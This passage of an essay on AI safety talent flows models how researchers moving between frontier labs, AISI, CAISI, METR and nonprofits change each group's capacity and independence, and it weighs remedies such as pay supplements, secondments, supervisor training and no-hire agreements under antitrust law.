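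The model probably overstates the loss to groups whose staff care little about money. AISI's researchers already accept far less than a lab would pay them, so AISI doesn't have to raise its pay by 78% whenever the labs do. The price effect should hurt groups most when candidates are seriously comparing two offers.

### The replacement effect

Even if pay doesn't change, an employer loses work while a job stands empty, and goes on losing it if the successor is less able. The new employer gains only the difference between the person it hired and its next-best candidate. For a single move,

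net effect = (hire's work − next-best candidate's work, at the new employer) − (work lost at the old employer through the vacancy and a weaker successor)

The person who replaces a departing researcher usually leaves a job too, so measuring the full effect of a hire requires following the chain of vacancies until it reaches someone who would otherwise not have worked in the field.

Suppose a research director leaves a small institute for a lab that already has many equally good researchers. We can score each person's contribution to safety in points per year and compare three years with the move to three years without it.

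| Employer | With the move | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Director at 8 a year: 24 | Next-best candidate at 7 a year: 21 | +3 |
| Institute | Empty for 9 months, then a successor at 6 a year: 13.5 | Director at 10 a year: 30 | −16.5 |
| Evaluator that loses the successor, from month 9 | Empty for 6 months, then a promoted junior at 3 a year: 5.25 | The successor stays, at 5 a year: 11.25 | −6 |
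| Total | | | −19.5 |

The chain ends when a fellowship graduate, who would otherwise have left the field, takes the junior's old job and does it as well as the junior did. By then the lab has gained 3 points and the two outside groups have lost 22.5.

Hiring the lab's next-best candidate would also have set off a chain of moves. If that person would have come from a university, at a loss to the university of five points, hiring the director instead avoids that loss and reduces the net loss to 14.5. If the candidate was already an engineer at the lab, hiring the director doesn't spare any outside group a loss.

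Without that saving, the move breaks even only if the director contributes 14.5 points a year at the lab, about twice as much as the next-best candidate would. This is possible if the director's research needs equipment or access that only a lab has.

A move from the lab to the institute has a very different result. Suppose a lab researcher worth eight points a year takes the directorship, and the lab finds a replacement worth seven within three months. The lab loses 4.75 points over three years. The institute gains 12 over the same period, because its next-best candidate was worth only six a year. The net gain is about seven points, or more if the directorship would otherwise have stayed empty.

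The scoring is the weak point because people in the field disagree about what the work is worth. Oliver Habryka thinks a lot of testing has been a waste, so he would give the institute's director a much lower score, which might make the move to the lab look harmless.

### Should senior researchers leave the labs?

Geoffrey Irving makes this kind of argument about real jobs. After leaving AISI, he cofounded Resolution, the alignment nonprofit he had planned. In an interview recorded at the end of June 2026 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said many safety researchers at labs are wrong to stay and should join governments. His interviewer, Tom Reed, had also left AISI for nonprofits.

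Irving's main reason is still that one more safety researcher adds less at a lab than outside it. He thinks people resist this because each sees their research agenda as unique. He advises them to "blur" their self-image a little and think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge. They could then advise a government on many subjects while the lab covered some of their old work.

The worked example supports Irving's argument when the lab has many similarly able researchers and the outside job is hard to fill. But a researcher who is one of many at a lab may also be one of many good applicants for an ordinary post at AISI, and then the move achieves little. The argument is therefore much stronger for a director's job than for a mid-level one.

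Another reason Irving gives, which the points don't capture, is that some governments listen mainly to other governments. When AISI presented findings from METR or Apollo Research alongside its own, foreign officials took them more seriously than if the evaluators had presented them alone. So one good researcher at AISI may make other groups' research more useful.

Access to models and computing power is the most obvious reason to stay at a lab. Bengio, who wants safety-minded staff to leave, acknowledges that they have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". Irving accepts that some research is easiest inside a lab, and a researcher doing that work could plausibly exceed the break-even point in the example. Embedded evaluators can now do a little of this research from outside, but only a few people have such posts.

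The effect of a hire also depends on which other jobs the researcher could do. Joe Carlsmith could help write Claude's guidelines only at Anthropic, as he argued when he took the job. Some researchers would make poor advisers to ministers, and others can't take the governance jobs available. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that these jobs are often tied to one city and may require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. A British researcher in California, for example, couldn't easily replace someone at CAISI.

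The hardest reply to assess is that people inside a lab can influence it. They can get safeguards built, as Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's classifiers shows, and they can put pressure on management. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their own companies. Bengio doubts that this achieves enough. He thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

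Departures could also change what the remaining staff believe. Irving distrusts the idea that a model trained to behave well will keep doing so once it surpasses people, and he thinks lab staff are more optimistic. He suggested that there might be an "evaporative cooling effect" in this belief. If the doubters are the most likely to leave, each departure makes the lab more confident. This is a problem for Irving's own advice, though he didn't present it as one, because the replacement may be just as able and much less worried.

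Irving still applies his argument only to the next few people who move, but Bengio's appeal has no such limit. The limit matters because a lab with a large team can lose a few people without much harm, but if everyone left, nobody would be there to check its next model. Both men also run nonprofits that want to hire the people they are addressing.

On balance, Irving seems right about a senior researcher with broad skills who has been offered a job that would otherwise go to someone much weaker. His advice is a poor fit for a specialist who needs a lab's training runs. For researchers between these two cases, the decision depends on who else has applied, which the employers know but the researcher usually doesn't.

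### The cases side by side

| Case | Direction of flow | Main cause | Effect on capacity | Effect on independence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Professors and new PhDs to companies | Pay and computing power | Far fewer papers from those who move, and fewer supervisors | Fewer people with tenure, though most weren't studying the labs | Strong on papers, weak on scrutiny |
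| AISI | In from labs, out to nonprofits and labs | Faster hiring and public service, then short terms | Rapid growth, but loss of its chief scientist | Depends more on access to models than on hires | Moderate, with no full record of leavers |
| CAISI | Out, with few replacements | Government decisions | Tiny staff, no hiring and no permanent head | White House influence and an end to publication | Good on events, poor on staff numbers |
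| Anthropic | Mostly from other labs, some from universities and nonprofits | Pay, access and mission | About eight or nine of 30 named people came from outside labs | Many experts now work for one company | A list from memory |
| METR | In from several sectors | Mission | Little loss to other groups | Most can still criticise labs | Names checked in public |
| Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic | Out to nonprofits, other labs or other fields | Dissent and dismissal | Labs lose staff, and outside groups gain some of them | More freedom to speak, but not about secrets | Good on moves, disputed on motives |
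| Embedded evaluators | Into labs without changing employer | Pressure for outside checks | Evaluators can study training | Labs can redact findings and end access | A few months of experience |
| Former ministers and officials | To labs, mostly after leaving office | Knowledge of government | Small | Possible undue influence | Good on moves, none on effects |
| Donor-funded fellows | Into government | Small public budgets | Gain for the host office | Donors may shape priorities | A few cases |
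| Patent examiners | To law firms whose applications they judged | Pay | Unclear | Leniency towards future employers | Strong, but from another field |

Universities and CAISI have both lost capacity, but for different reasons, so the same remedy is unlikely to help both. Higher salaries might keep a young professor, but they can't fill CAISI posts that the government isn't advertising.

A group can gain capacity while losing some independence. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, can examine more than it could from outside but depends more on Anthropic's goodwill.

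### Remedies

A pay supplement, such as AISI's technical allowance, helps most when a good candidate would take a public job for somewhat less than a lab pays, but it can't close a tenfold gap. Under the price model with an elasticity of 0.2, 10% more spending across the field raises pay by about 8% and headcount by less than 2%. A supplement at outside groups can still be worthwhile, because the aim is partly to change where people work, but it should go to the few senior posts that are hardest to fill.

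Longer terms would reduce the time that jobs stand empty. If a post is vacant for four months between appointments, it is empty 14% of the time with two-year terms and 8% with four-year terms. Staff would also have longer to lose any loyalty to a former employer. But some researchers join AISI because the commitment is short, and longer terms might deter them. AISI could instead keep the two-year term and offer a second one before people start looking for other work.

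Secondments suit people who want to serve in government without giving up their career. The sender loses the person for a time, but it can plan for their return and need not find a permanent successor. Universities and nonprofits are the best senders. A researcher on loan from a frontier lab knows more about the newest models, but will soon return to a company that the institute tests. Such a person could help design tests or train colleagues, while taking no part in judgements about their employer and its rivals. Secondments don't add people to the field, so sending many researchers to AISI would leave gaps elsewhere.

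Training more supervisors is the most direct way to address the shortage. In the example of the research director, filling the vacancy in three months instead of nine saves the institute three points, while a successor worth eight points a year instead of six saves it 4.5. A small institute should therefore have a deputy who can already do most of the director's job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that research managers are particularly hard to hire and notes that a good one need not be a great researcher. Some people who now want to run their own experiments might do more good by managing others.

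Senior operations staff are scarce, according to the same review. An institute with no one to run recruitment and finance can't grow, even if it has money and willing researchers. Training a head of operations doesn't require years of work on frontier models. The review found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of leaders and founders, so a funder planning a large programme for future directors should first find out how many vacancies there are.

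Small employers have little reason to pay to train supervisors, because a lab can hire them afterwards. Governments and donors are better placed to pay, since the public benefits wherever supervisors end up, as long as they don't all go to labs. Labs train supervisors too, including Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI and who later founded METR.

In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) described a choice in science policy between funding jobs and funding training. Funding jobs raises demand for researchers, but much of the money goes into pay if supply can't respond, while funding training raises supply but takes years to work. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest making it easier for researchers to change fields, for example through affordable online courses and interdisciplinary research. Resolution similarly plans to recruit mathematicians, physicists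 and computer scientists, and no evaluator has to replace those who come from outside AI safety.

Funding should also grow steadily. The US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the doubling brought no dramatic rise in high-quality research, made some problems worse for younger scientists, and caused more harm as soon as it ended. The same could happen in AI safety if donors pay for thousands of fellowships and then cut back before the graduates find permanent jobs.

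An agreement that labs won't recruit from evaluators could be illegal, even if it seems like the simplest remedy. American antitrust law treats employers as competitors if they hire from the same pool, even when they sell different things, and nonprofits have no general exemption. Agreeing not to hire one another's staff can be a crime if the agreement isn't part of a legitimate collaboration. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. Four of the six later paid $415 million to settle workers' claims that the agreements had held down their pay.

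Courts are more likely to accept a narrow restriction on hiring if a genuine collaboration needs it. A clause barring Anthropic from hiring METR's six embedded staff for a year would be much easier to defend than a promise by every lab not to recruit any evaluators. California's courts are still wary of no-hire clauses. In 2007 an appeal court there refused to enforce one that barred a client from hiring a consultancy's staff, partly because it covered employees who had never worked for that client.

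A lab can also decide on its own not to approach people who have recently assessed it. This carries less legal risk than an agreement, because antitrust law applies mainly to employers acting together, but the lab can more easily abandon the policy when it badly wants someone. Both kinds of restriction limit evaluators' career prospects.

Delaying a recruit's start date doesn't restrict anyone's choice of job. A lab that hires a small institute's research director can usually wait three months if it already has many comparable people, and the institute can use that time to look for a successor while the director is still there to train a deputy.
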